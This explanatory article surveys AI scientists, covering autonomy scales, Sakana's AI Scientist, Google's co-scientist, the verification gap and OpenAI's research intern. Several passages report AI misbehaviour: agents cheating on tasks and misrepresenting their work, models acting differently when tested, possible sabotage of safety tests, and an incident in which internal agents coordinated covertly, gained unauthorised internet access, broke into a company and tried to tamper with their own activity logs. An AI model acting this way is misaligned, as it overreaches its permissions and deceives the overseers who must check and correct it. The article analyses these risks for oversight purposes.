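# AI scientists as a threshold for caution: what automated research requires, why it could speed up AI progress, and what oversight should come first

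## What an AI scientist is and why the line matters

An AI scientist is an artificial intelligence system that carries out research itself, from choosing or refining a question to judging the result. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the idea from Stanford programs of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements to Adam, a laboratory robot of the 2000s. Adam represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in formal logic, picked experiments that would tell them apart, ran those experiments, interpreted the data and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King, one of its builders, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles.

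Adam could study little besides yeast. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have since made much more general research systems possible, and the companies that build them want above all to apply them to AI research. In automated AI research, AI systems design, train and test new AI systems. That prospect is why governments now take an interest in whether a program assists scientists or does the research itself.

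Two proper names resemble the general term "AI scientist". The AI Scientist, in capitals, is a system made by the company Sakana AI. Scientist AI is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals and takes no actions, which makes it almost the opposite of an AI scientist.

### The steps of research

In most fields, a researcher chooses a question, forms a hypothesis, designs a test, runs it, analyses the data, judges the result and decides what to do next. Suppose a company's newest model is worse at arithmetic than its predecessor. A researcher asks why, suspects that a recent batch of training text contained wrong sums, and plans to train two small models, one with the batch and one without. The researcher runs both, compares the scores, considers whether chance or some other difference could explain the gap, and either cleans the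 data or looks for another cause.

An AI research assistant does tasks that a human researcher sets and checks. It could write the code for this experiment, launch the runs, plot the scores and even suggest the hypothesis. The researcher would still decide whether the hypothesis deserved two training runs, whether small models made a fair test, and whether the gap settled the matter. An AI scientist also makes these decisions, which link one step to the next. The number of automated steps is therefore a poor guide to which kind of system one has. By King's strict standard, a system with a break anywhere in the loop is still a tool.

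Most of the current candidates are agents, AI models that take many steps toward a goal using tools such as a code editor or a browser. An agent may be an assistant or a scientist, because the word describes how the system works, not who makes the decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because humans direct it, such a system is still an assistant, however long its tasks are.

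AI research has its own version of the steps and involves far more building. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's database of occupations, divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. The tasks include watching a training run for signs of failure and deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. AI could plausibly take over these two tasks at very different times.

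### Levels of autonomy

King proposes a scale from 0 to 5 for how much of the scientific process happens without human intervention. The last column applies his definitions to familiar tools.

| Level | What the system does | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Performs only the calculations or searches that someone requests | Form the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions | A statistics package |
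| 1: task | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result | AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins |
| 2: workflow | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses | Select, approve and intervene repeatedly | Google's AI co-scientist, which generates and ranks biomedical hypotheses |
| 3: closed loop | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits | Eve, Adam's successor, which screens drug compounds |
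| 4: research programme | Forms subsidiary questions and pursues them across a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points | None of the systems King tabulates |
| 5: open-ended | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Take no part in the process of discovery | None |

The AI Scientist is hard to place. It goes from an idea through code and experiments to a written paper, but King judges that it only partly revises its ideas and works only in software, which puts it around Levels 2 and 3. Other scales differ more sharply. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey of AI scientists, gives the same system the highest of its five levels because the released code uses results to choose the next step, though in most such systems this feedback is mechanical. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts it in the middle of its five levels, "human-verified,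 AI-executed", together with ordinary coding agents and Google's AI co-scientist. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ranks the co-scientist higher, as an "autonomous scientific partner", the third of its four levels.

These disagreements are about what to measure. One survey's criterion is whether results feed back automatically, and another's is who has the authority to validate them. Authority seems the more useful criterion for caution, because a system can repeat a loop all night without anyone having to rely on its conclusions. A high level also doesn't guarantee quality. King points out that a Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

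A single number for a whole laboratory can also mislead. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on a model for mathematics and search, rates AI's autonomy in each task of developing that model. It uses a similar scale, whose top level begins where the AI sets its own objectives. Running experiments and deploying models reached Level 4, while designing the architecture and learning algorithms stayed at Level 2 and never rose above Level 3.

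### What autonomous research requires

To close the loop, a system must first stay coherent over long stretches of work. Wei and colleagues list memory among the core abilities of scientific agents, along with planning, tool use, collaboration between agents and self-improvement. Without memory, an agent repeats failed experiments or forgets its original goal. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that in 2023 the best systems could do only seconds-long AI research tasks, and that they now complete tasks that take human experts hours to days. But Epoch AI notes that the usual tests of task length leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

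Choosing worthwhile problems is a different skill, which researchers often call taste. King thinks people are still better at identifying questions that are important rather than merely tractable. There is some evidence that AI is improving at this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. However, the systems were choosing between ideas they had been given, which is much easier than coming up with one.

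The system must also detect its own errors. A simulation may implement the wrong model, or a statistical analysis may be mathematically correct but answer the wrong question. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory or in the experiment, and King lists telling these apart among the requirements for higher autonomy. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that present systems also sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. An assistant that does this wastes its supervisor's time, but an AI scientist would go on to base its next experiment on the false result.

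Finally, the system needs some way to act, through computers or laboratory equipment. Laboratory work is slow, and a wrong command can damage an instrument or create a hazard. AI research, by contrast, happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, and the companies doing it have unmatched data on their own workflows. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore think AI research may well be automated before most other work.

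### The case for caution

The argument for treating AI scientists as a threshold has four premises:

1. AI systems that do research on their own are feasible.
2. Such systems could speed up AI progress.
3. People would check less of the work.
4. Present methods cannot show that the systems' aims are sound.

Each can be doubted separately, and people who reject the conclusion often have only one of them in mind.

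Chan, Winter and colleagues, whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. King writes that no existing system matches the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist, and he describes the output of systems such as The AI Scientist as largely incremental. Systems that do well on benchmarks also don't always speed up work in practice. The two positions are closer than they look, because the rest of the argument needs only systems that can do AI research. Someone could accept that such systems are feasible while doubting that AI will soon be able to lead research in other fields, such as biology.

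AI scientists could speed up AI progress through a feedback loop in which better AI systems do better research, which produces better AI systems. The extended form of this loop is called recursive self-improvement, and researchers use growth models to study whether each gain would outpace the rising difficulty of the next. Several constraints could slow the loop because experiments need computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI progress to 2030 slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates dramatically.

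There is already some evidence on whether people would check less. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a company can delegate: executing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. Execution has gone furthest, with Anthropic's model Claude writing more than 90 per cent of the code that enters the company's codebase. On review, the paper reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, one or two in every thousand, and that people read about 50 of those, or roughly one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. This figure understates how much people look at, because it covers only safety monitoring and does not count engineers reading an agent's code before using it. Still, there is an incentive to check less, because Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80 per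 cent of their time waiting for a human, and that wait holds the work back more as other steps speed up.

Decisions are the part of research that people delegate least to AI. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the overall direction and make the consequential choices about whether to go ahead. They also treat it as a warning that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026. On Epoch AI's rubric, however, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. The steep rise is therefore mainly in how much of the execution Claude does.

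Automation could plausibly improve oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Agents could narrow this gap because they leave extensive logs, can work under continuous monitoring that human employees would not accept, and free researchers' time for checking. But they also produce more work to check, perhaps in forms that people find harder to follow, and researchers who stop doing the work by hand may lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. Whether the gap narrows or widens overall is an empirical question, and a company can use the freed time to make its models more capable instead of checking their work.

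The remaining premise concerns misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. After training a model, developers infer its aims from how it behaves in tests, because they cannot read them from its code. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which weakens this inference because good behaviour in tests may not continue outside them. Pistillo and colleagues add that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

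None of this shows that current models have bad aims. A test that misses planted misalignment is weak, but that isn't evidence of how often misalignment arises on its own. A sceptic could also point out that employers can't prove the aims of their staff either, and that they manage with permissions, audits and colleagues who notice things. The comparison is only partly useful, because agents that run on the same model may share the same flaw, including the ones reviewing the others' work, and Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026.

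Unverified aims in a model would be tolerable if people kept checking everything that mattered, and lighter checking would be much less dangerous if developers could verify those aims. Faster progress raises the stakes and leaves less time for correction, but the case for caution does not depend on it. Pistillo and colleagues hold that a misaligned agent inside a research process could corrupt its successor's training or sabotage safety tests even without an intelligence explosion.

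### Risk before release

Such an agent would do this work inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. A model deployed this way can do valuable work without any customer using it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, because AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, and automating their work helps the leading company extend its lead.

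Unlike most products, AI models can be dangerous before they reach customers, so testing them just before release, as a manufacturer crash-tests a car before selling it, is not enough. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains why in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and the model itself can pursue unintended goals while it trains or works. Internal versions may also have fewer safeguards and wider access than public ones. Kwon and Casper give the examples of models that comply with any request, and of systems with permission to change experimental code or launch training runs.

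Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. Outsiders seldom get to examine internal systems like these. One exception was a pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

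Companies mainly use capability thresholds to decide when to add precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these as levels at which specific AI capabilities would pose severe risk and require new protections. Several developers have written one for automated AI research. If a company checks the threshold only at release, the model may already have spent weeks helping to build its successor, so METR asks for tests before widespread internal use. Deciding where to set the threshold is harder than deciding when to test, because a system that runs experiments almost unaided but still needs a person to design the algorithm has crossed the line for some tasks and not for others.

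## Sakana's AI Scientist and Google's AI co-scientist: a system that writes the paper and a system that advises

Two well-documented research systems leave very different decisions to people. The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI, takes a broad topic in machine learning and returns a finished paper. Google's AI co-scientist takes a biologist's question and returns a ranked list of hypotheses, and the biologist decides whether to test them. *Nature* published papers on both in 2026.

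### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the AI Scientist. The first needs a human-written code template, such as a script that trains a small language model on Shakespeare's works. A larger language model, prompted to act as an ambitious doctoral student, proposes variations on the template and scores each one for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches an academic database in up to ten rounds and discards ideas that look too much like existing work.

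For each surviving idea, the system plans up to five experiments. A coding assistant edits the code template and runs it. If the code crashes, the assistant reads the error message and tries to fix it, up to four times. The system records every outcome in a journal. It then writes the paper from these notes, filling in a blank conference template section by section and searching for references while it writes.

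The last step is an automated review. A language model writes five separate reviews under the guidelines of a leading conference, and a further call to the model, in the role of conference chair, merges them into a decision. Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with real ones using balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on accepted papers and accuracy on rejected ones so that a reviewer can't score well by rejecting everything. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, the automated reviewer scored 66 per cent. Human reviewers scored the same in an earlier experiment where two committees judged the same submissions.

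The automated reviewer and the human committees made different kinds of mistakes, which the average does not show. The automated reviewer accepted 52 per cent of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 per cent for the human committees. The comparison is rough because the papers came from different conferences. Still, a reviewer that accepts half of the rejected papers is a poor final check on a system that can write papers continuously.

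The second version needs no template. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AI Scientist-v2* that the first version tended towards short-sighted experiments because each one built directly on the one before. The new version uses a tree search. It writes several variants of an experiment, runs them in parallel, and marks those that crash or produce confusing graphs as faulty. It then either repairs a faulty variant or develops a promising one. The search has four stages: get a prototype working, tune its settings, run the main experiments, and remove components one at a time to see which of them matter. A language model picks the best variant at the end of each stage. The system then repeats that experiment with different random starting points, which gives some idea of how much of a result is luck.

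*The AI Scientist* (2024), which introduced the first version of the system, reports a cost of about $15 per paper. For the second version, Lu and colleagues report a running time of several hours to more than 15 hours per paper. Neither figure includes the attempts that someone has to discard.

### The workshop paper

In 2025 the team submitted three papers written by the second version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the acceptance threshold and, by Sakana AI's count, higher than that of 55 per cent of the human-written papers. The other two scored below the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had promised, because researchers have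 not yet agreed on how to treat papers written by AI.

People chose which ideas to pursue and which manuscripts to submit, but nobody edited the text, the code or the results. The system generated about 40 ideas, from which the team picked three. It ran each one several times, and the team submitted the best manuscript from each set. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out, and say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it does so. They also argue that the selection only saved money, since the same papers would have existed anyway among a larger pile. That is true, but someone would still have had to find them. One of the selection criteria was whether the code correctly implemented the idea, a judgement that an AI scientist is supposed to make for itself.

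The workshop was also fairly easy to get into, accepting about 70 per cent of submissions compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. The team's researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

The successful paper tested whether a neural network would get better at combining familiar parts in new ways if it was penalised for sharp changes in its internal representations between one step of a sequence and the next, and found that it did not. When the team read the code, they found that about 57 per cent of the examples overlapped between the training data and the test data, which could make the results unreliable. The paper was also unclear about which part of the network the penalty applied to, and one reviewer who recommended acceptance described it as acting on the network's hidden state, its running memory, when it acted on the representation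 of the input. Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions the overlap. Workshop reviewers rarely inspect code, whoever wrote the paper, so acceptance is weak evidence that the experiment was sound.

### What outside evaluators found

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first version of the system on a topic they chose, how to reduce the energy used by recommender systems (software that suggests films or products). They supplied two ideas and the system added ten. It classified all twelve as novel, including some well-known techniques. Five experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix. The other seven became papers, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers.

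One of the failures shows how an error can go uncorrected through every step. In an experiment on an energy-saving way of testing a model, the system was supposed to vary one setting from 2 to 5. It left the setting at 2 throughout and never re-ran the standard method for comparison. The paper then reported that the energy-saving method performed better, although by design it can only save energy. The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers and made fair complaints about the small dataset, but it missed the serious faults.

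The exercise cost $42 in model fees, or $6 a paper. Each paper also took about three and a half hours of human work, including the time to write the template. Beel and colleagues compare the output to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but they call the system a significant step because an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours.

These failure rates are now old. The evaluation covered one topic and one dataset and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. Lu and colleagues found that paper quality rose steadily with newer models, though their automated reviewer did the scoring.

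*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper by the developers of a rival system called SAGE, later compared SAGE with the second version of The AI Scientist on twelve topics. A language model scored the results without knowing which system had produced them. SAGE scored 52.0 and The AI Scientist 48.2, a small gap for a test with a single AI judge, run by SAGE's own developers. The mismatches between papers and code are more informative. One paper by The AI Scientist described a simulation using two standard particle-physics programs, but the code fitted a simple formula to labels it had generated itself. The code ran without crashing and produced results, so a reader would have had to open it to learn that the paper described a different experiment. SAGE's papers had similar problems.

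### How the co-scientist ranks hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built from agents that all run on Google's Gemini model but have different instructions. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language, along with any constraints, such as the equipment available. A supervisor agent divides up the work.

A generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists. A reflection agent checks each proposal for errors and novelty, as a peer reviewer would. It can search the web, and when the team compared versions of the system, web access stopped it from inventing ideas that seemed new but were implausible. Another agent groups similar hypotheses so that the system doesn't spend time on near-duplicates.

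The hypotheses then compete in a tournament. A ranking agent simulates a debate about the merits of two hypotheses at a time and picks a winner. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as chess players do, which rises with a win and falls with a loss. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the top-rated hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament. A final agent looks for patterns in the debates, passes them back to the other agents as advice, and writes a summary for the scientist. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Co-Scientist* (2026), adds that most of the computing goes into checking hypotheses rather than producing them.

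Across 203 research goals, the co-scientist rated the hypotheses it produced later in a run higher than earlier ones. This is encouraging but somewhat circular, because the system was rating its own work. In a small independent check, biomedical experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 questions, with 1 as the best. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but the preference was slight, since random ranking would give each system an average of about 2.5.

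### What people tested in the laboratory

The laboratory results are better evidence. Most concern acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The co-scientist looked for existing drugs that might have a new use against it.

| Question | What people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia: drugs already approved for other uses | 5 drugs that oncologists chose with the help of the system's 30 top-ranked hypotheses | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
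| Leukaemia: drugs with no earlier evidence against the disease | 3 drugs that experts chose from the system's ranked list | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia: drug combinations | 7 combinations, each in two cell lines | 5 worked better together in one cell line, 3 in the other |
| Liver fibrosis (scarring) | Drugs for 3 biological targets that experts selected | 2 reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown livers |
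| How certain DNA elements spread between bacterial species | No new experiment: comparison with an unpublished discovery | The top-ranked hypothesis matched |

KIRA6 was the one success among the drugs with no earlier evidence. It halved growth in one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, against 180 in non-cancerous control cells. That 18-fold difference suggests that a dose could kill the cancer and spare healthy tissue. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so in those cases the drug would harm healthy cells first. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that success in a dish does not guarantee success in patients. Binimetinib, the most potent of the approved drugs they tested, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with heavily treated leukaemia patients, and the co-scientist proposed using it earlier in the disease.

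The bacterial result is the most striking. A research group had discovered, but not yet published, that some mobile pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance reach many kinds of bacteria by borrowing tails from different viruses. Given a short description of the problem, the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first within two days. The group had helped by asking a question they already knew had an interesting answer, but the system still found that answer among many plausible ones.

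In all of this work, scientists set the goals and constraints, chose which candidates to test, and ran and interpreted the experiments. The system could therefore be wrong quite often without doing much damage. For example, two of the three novel leukaemia drugs had little effect, but testing them wasted only a few assays.

### Closing more of the loop

*Nature* published papers on both the co-scientist and Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that goes a little further. Nature Asia (2026) reports that Robin proposed a drug candidate for an eye condition and then suggested follow-up studies of the underlying mechanism, which pointed to new drug targets. Both teams say a scientist would always remain in the loop.

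One system has collected new data from the physical world by itself. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that owns the system, gave it three psychology topics and a set of established tests (*Closing the empirical loop*, 2025). The system formed hypotheses, designed a study, ran it online with 288 human participants, wrote the analysis code in sessions of more than eight hours, and produced three manuscripts. Two of these reused the data collected for the first. All three found little or no relationship between the abilities they compared, such as visual memory and the ability to rotate shapes mentally.

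Each project took about 17 hours of processing and cost about $114. The human participants cost about $4,500. Even split across the three projects, that is about 13 times the cost of the AI.

Online psychology experiments are easy to automate because recruitment and testing already happen through software. Chemistry needs robots. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* describes A-Lab, an automated laboratory that synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned whether it had correctly identified what it had made. An automated chemistry system has to identify substances from its instrument readings as well as make them.

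Physical experiments also take time that no model can save. In the leukaemia work, cells had to be exposed to the drugs for 72 to 96 hours before the effect of a combination could be measured, longer than the co-scientist needed to explain the spread of the bacterial DNA. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect that as ideas come to take almost no effort to produce, the backlog will shift to laboratory experiments. They cite estimates that bringing a new drug to market costs about $2.6 billion and that this cost roughly doubles every nine years, even after inflation. Clinical trials are also limited by the number of volunteers.

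Simulation can replace some of this work. Tomašev and colleagues recommend it as a filter but not as proof, because simulations are often crude and AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit a simulation's flaws. They expect progress to be fastest in fields where computers can check the results, as they can in much of AI research.

### The verification gap

Where experiments need few resources, research is limited by how quickly people can check it. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) studied FARS, a system that began running in February 2026 and wrote more than 166 papers in 417 hours, about one every two and a half hours. Checking a paper properly means reading its code and perhaps re-running it, so a single expert could not keep up with FARS, let alone with a hundred copies of it.

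AI systems produce claims faster than anyone can establish whether they are true, a problem known as the verification gap. *Autonomous Research Agents* measures part of this gap by examining what outsiders would have available to check the work of 24 systems. It found released code for 83 per cent of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a particular run for only 38 per cent. It also found a reported method for checking that ideas were new for only 38 per cent. Of the nine systems that used results to choose their next step, only one had an independent check inside the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

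AI can help sort AI-generated papers for checking. Pal and Mueller built a tool that groups FARS's papers by topic and by the weaknesses that an automated reviewer found, such as poor comparisons with existing methods. But about three-quarters of the 103 papers they analysed scored between 5 and 6, so the scores are of little help in deciding which to trust. Pal and Mueller present the tool as a way to direct human attention and warn that automated reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems they review.

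Newer systems have narrowed the gap most where results can be checked without relying on a language model's opinion. In mathematics, a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof, so people only have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant. In machine learning, a score on hidden test data can provide a similar check. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) gave teams of agents 24 biomedical prediction tasks. The agents criticised one another's proposals before using computing power on them and kept a record of failed approaches. If an improvement was small enough to be luck, they ran the experiment again from a different random start. On average they did better than 74 per cent of the human entries on public leaderboards, compared with 66 per cent for the best rival agent. They also improved the training of a small language model, reaching a given level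 of performance in 34 experiments where a single agent needed 65.

The second of these results is a small, fairly trustworthy piece of automated AI research. However, the agents did not have to decide what counted as success, as a researcher must when studying *why* a model fails or whether it is safe, because no leaderboard scores the answers to those questions.

Progress is more modest for open-ended claims. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which a paper scored well for its writing although the project contained duplicate result files and lacked a necessary control experiment. The system labels each result by how mature the evidence is, from a pilot signal to an audited claim, and is meant to stop the writing agent from claiming more than the label allows. Looking back through the system's records, Wang, Xie and colleagues found eight clear cases in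 which an earlier trial had changed a later decision, and five kinds of failure, including outdated numbers and unsupported statistics, that the system had blocked, toned down or sent for repair. They don't claim that it outperforms other systems. Better records make each check quicker, but there is no evidence yet that checking overall has caught up with production.

### Dual use

Besides the verification gap, which concerns claims that may be false, there is a risk that people will misuse correct results. Research is dual-use when the same knowledge can serve beneficial and harmful ends, and biology and chemistry offer many examples. A system that can find a compound that kills leukaemia cells at very low doses may also help someone look for one that kills healthy cells. An explanation of how resistance genes cross between bacteria could help people stop the genes from spreading or spread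 them deliberately.

Google DeepMind says it commissioned independent tests of whether people could misuse the co-scientist for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes. It says it then built classifiers, which are programs that flag unethical research goals and limit unsafe information, but its announcement gives no error rates. Such classifiers should work best against openly harmful requests. Someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions is much harder to catch, because each question may have a legitimate use.

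The laboratory bottleneck offers some protection against misuse. A malicious user with a hypothesis about a toxin still needs the skill, equipment and time to make it, and these requirements slow them down just as they slow down a drug company. Automated laboratories would weaken this protection by speeding up the work for both.

### Safeguards before autonomy

In *Risks of AI scientists: prioritizing safeguarding over autonomy* (2025), Tang, Jin and colleagues sort risks like these by the user's intent, the scientific field and the effect on the outside world. The intent category includes accidents and cases where a user hides a harmful aim inside harmless-looking tasks. They argue that developers have put far more effort into making AI scientists capable than into making them safe, and that safety should take priority.

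Their framework has three parts. Human regulation means training, licensing and auditing the people who build and use the systems. Agent alignment means making the model itself recognise and refuse dangerous work. Agent regulation and environmental feedback, the third part, means having the system take account of the effects of its actions, for example by trying a procedure in simulation before a robot performs it. The parts are meant to back one another up, so a request that gets past the model's training can still fail because the user has no licence or the simulation shows a hazard.

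Critics can reply that these safeguards remove the benefit of automation. If a person must approve every step, the system works only as fast as that person, and a research group may gain nothing by replacing its assistant.

The strength of this reply depends on how much time and money an experiment takes. Oncologists looked through 30 of the co-scientist's hypotheses before choosing drugs to test, and the tests then took days. Their review added little delay and probably saved money by keeping weak candidates out of the laboratory. The second version of the AI Scientist, by contrast, may try 30 experiments for one paper, at any time of day, each limited to one hour. Paying someone to approve each experiment would soon cost far more than the computing, and that person would probably stop reading carefully long before the thirtieth.

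But the framework does not require approval at every step. People could approve the research question, any order for hazardous materials, any command to a physical instrument and any release of results, and leave the system alone in between, which would preserve most of the speed. The weakness is that safety between approvals would depend on the model's alignment, which developers cannot yet verify, and on automated checks, which they cannot yet fully trust. In a chemistry laboratory, the few dangerous steps are fairly easy to identify because they involve a substance or a machine. In research on AI itself, a harmful step may be a small change to a training script that looks like hundreds of others, and a few approvals could miss it.

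## OpenAI's automated research intern and the planned AI researcher

OpenAI has set dates for automating its own research. In a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He described these goals as the core thrust of the company's research programme, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal and was making strong progress towards the researcher.

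### What counts as an intern

OpenAI's definition limits the intern to "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

A task is well defined when someone has already decided what to do and how to recognise success. "Make this training script run faster without changing its results" is well defined, but "Find out why the new model reasons badly" isn't, because part of the job is working out what would count as an answer. Human direction means that a researcher picks the task, steps in when the agent goes wrong and decides what to do with the result. The few days refer to how long a skilled person would need, and the agent may finish much sooner. Most research projects take much longer than a few days, commonly months.

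The definition doesn't include a minimum success rate, so a system that completed one such task in three, with several corrections along the way, would arguably satisfy it.

OpenAI describes the 2028 system more loosely, as an automated researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend) under human supervision. That supervision puts the goal closer to Level 4 on King's scale than to Level 5, where people take no part.

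### Running time and spending

Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use coding agents. In mid-August, the research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than the prices it charges.

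Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays adds up the hours of every agent, including the subagents that other agents launch. It means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, which is not the same as three extra researchers for each human one. Suppose an agent launches four subagents to try different fixes for the same bug, and each runs for two hours. The subagents alone have used a full agent-workday, even if three of the fixes fail and an experienced engineer would have found the working one in twenty minutes.

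Running time can also understate how much work an agent does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An hour of agent time may therefore produce a day's worth of code, but it may also produce nothing, and the total hours don't show which.

OpenAI also tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which in August 2026 reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The number rose alongside use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company notes that its available computing power also grew a great deal. A higher count doesn't necessarily mean more useful research either, because an agent that makes good experiments easier to launch also makes pointless ones easier to launch.

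Researchers at OpenAI also ask their colleagues for less help. This is perhaps a more convincing sign that the agents are useful, since researchers would probably have kept asking if the agents' answers were useless. Posts to one of the main internal support channels have declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have moved. One team has stopped holding the office hours where it helped troubleshoot other people's experiments. These changes still don't measure research progress, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such numbers because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

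A better approach is to fix the result and compare how long people take to reach it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. They were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared only the two models, so it does not measure how much either one helps compared with working without AI. The task could also be scored by the script's running time, while most research questions have no obvious score.

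### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI published newer figures in a follow-up on 18 November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for work completed without any human intervention:

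| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

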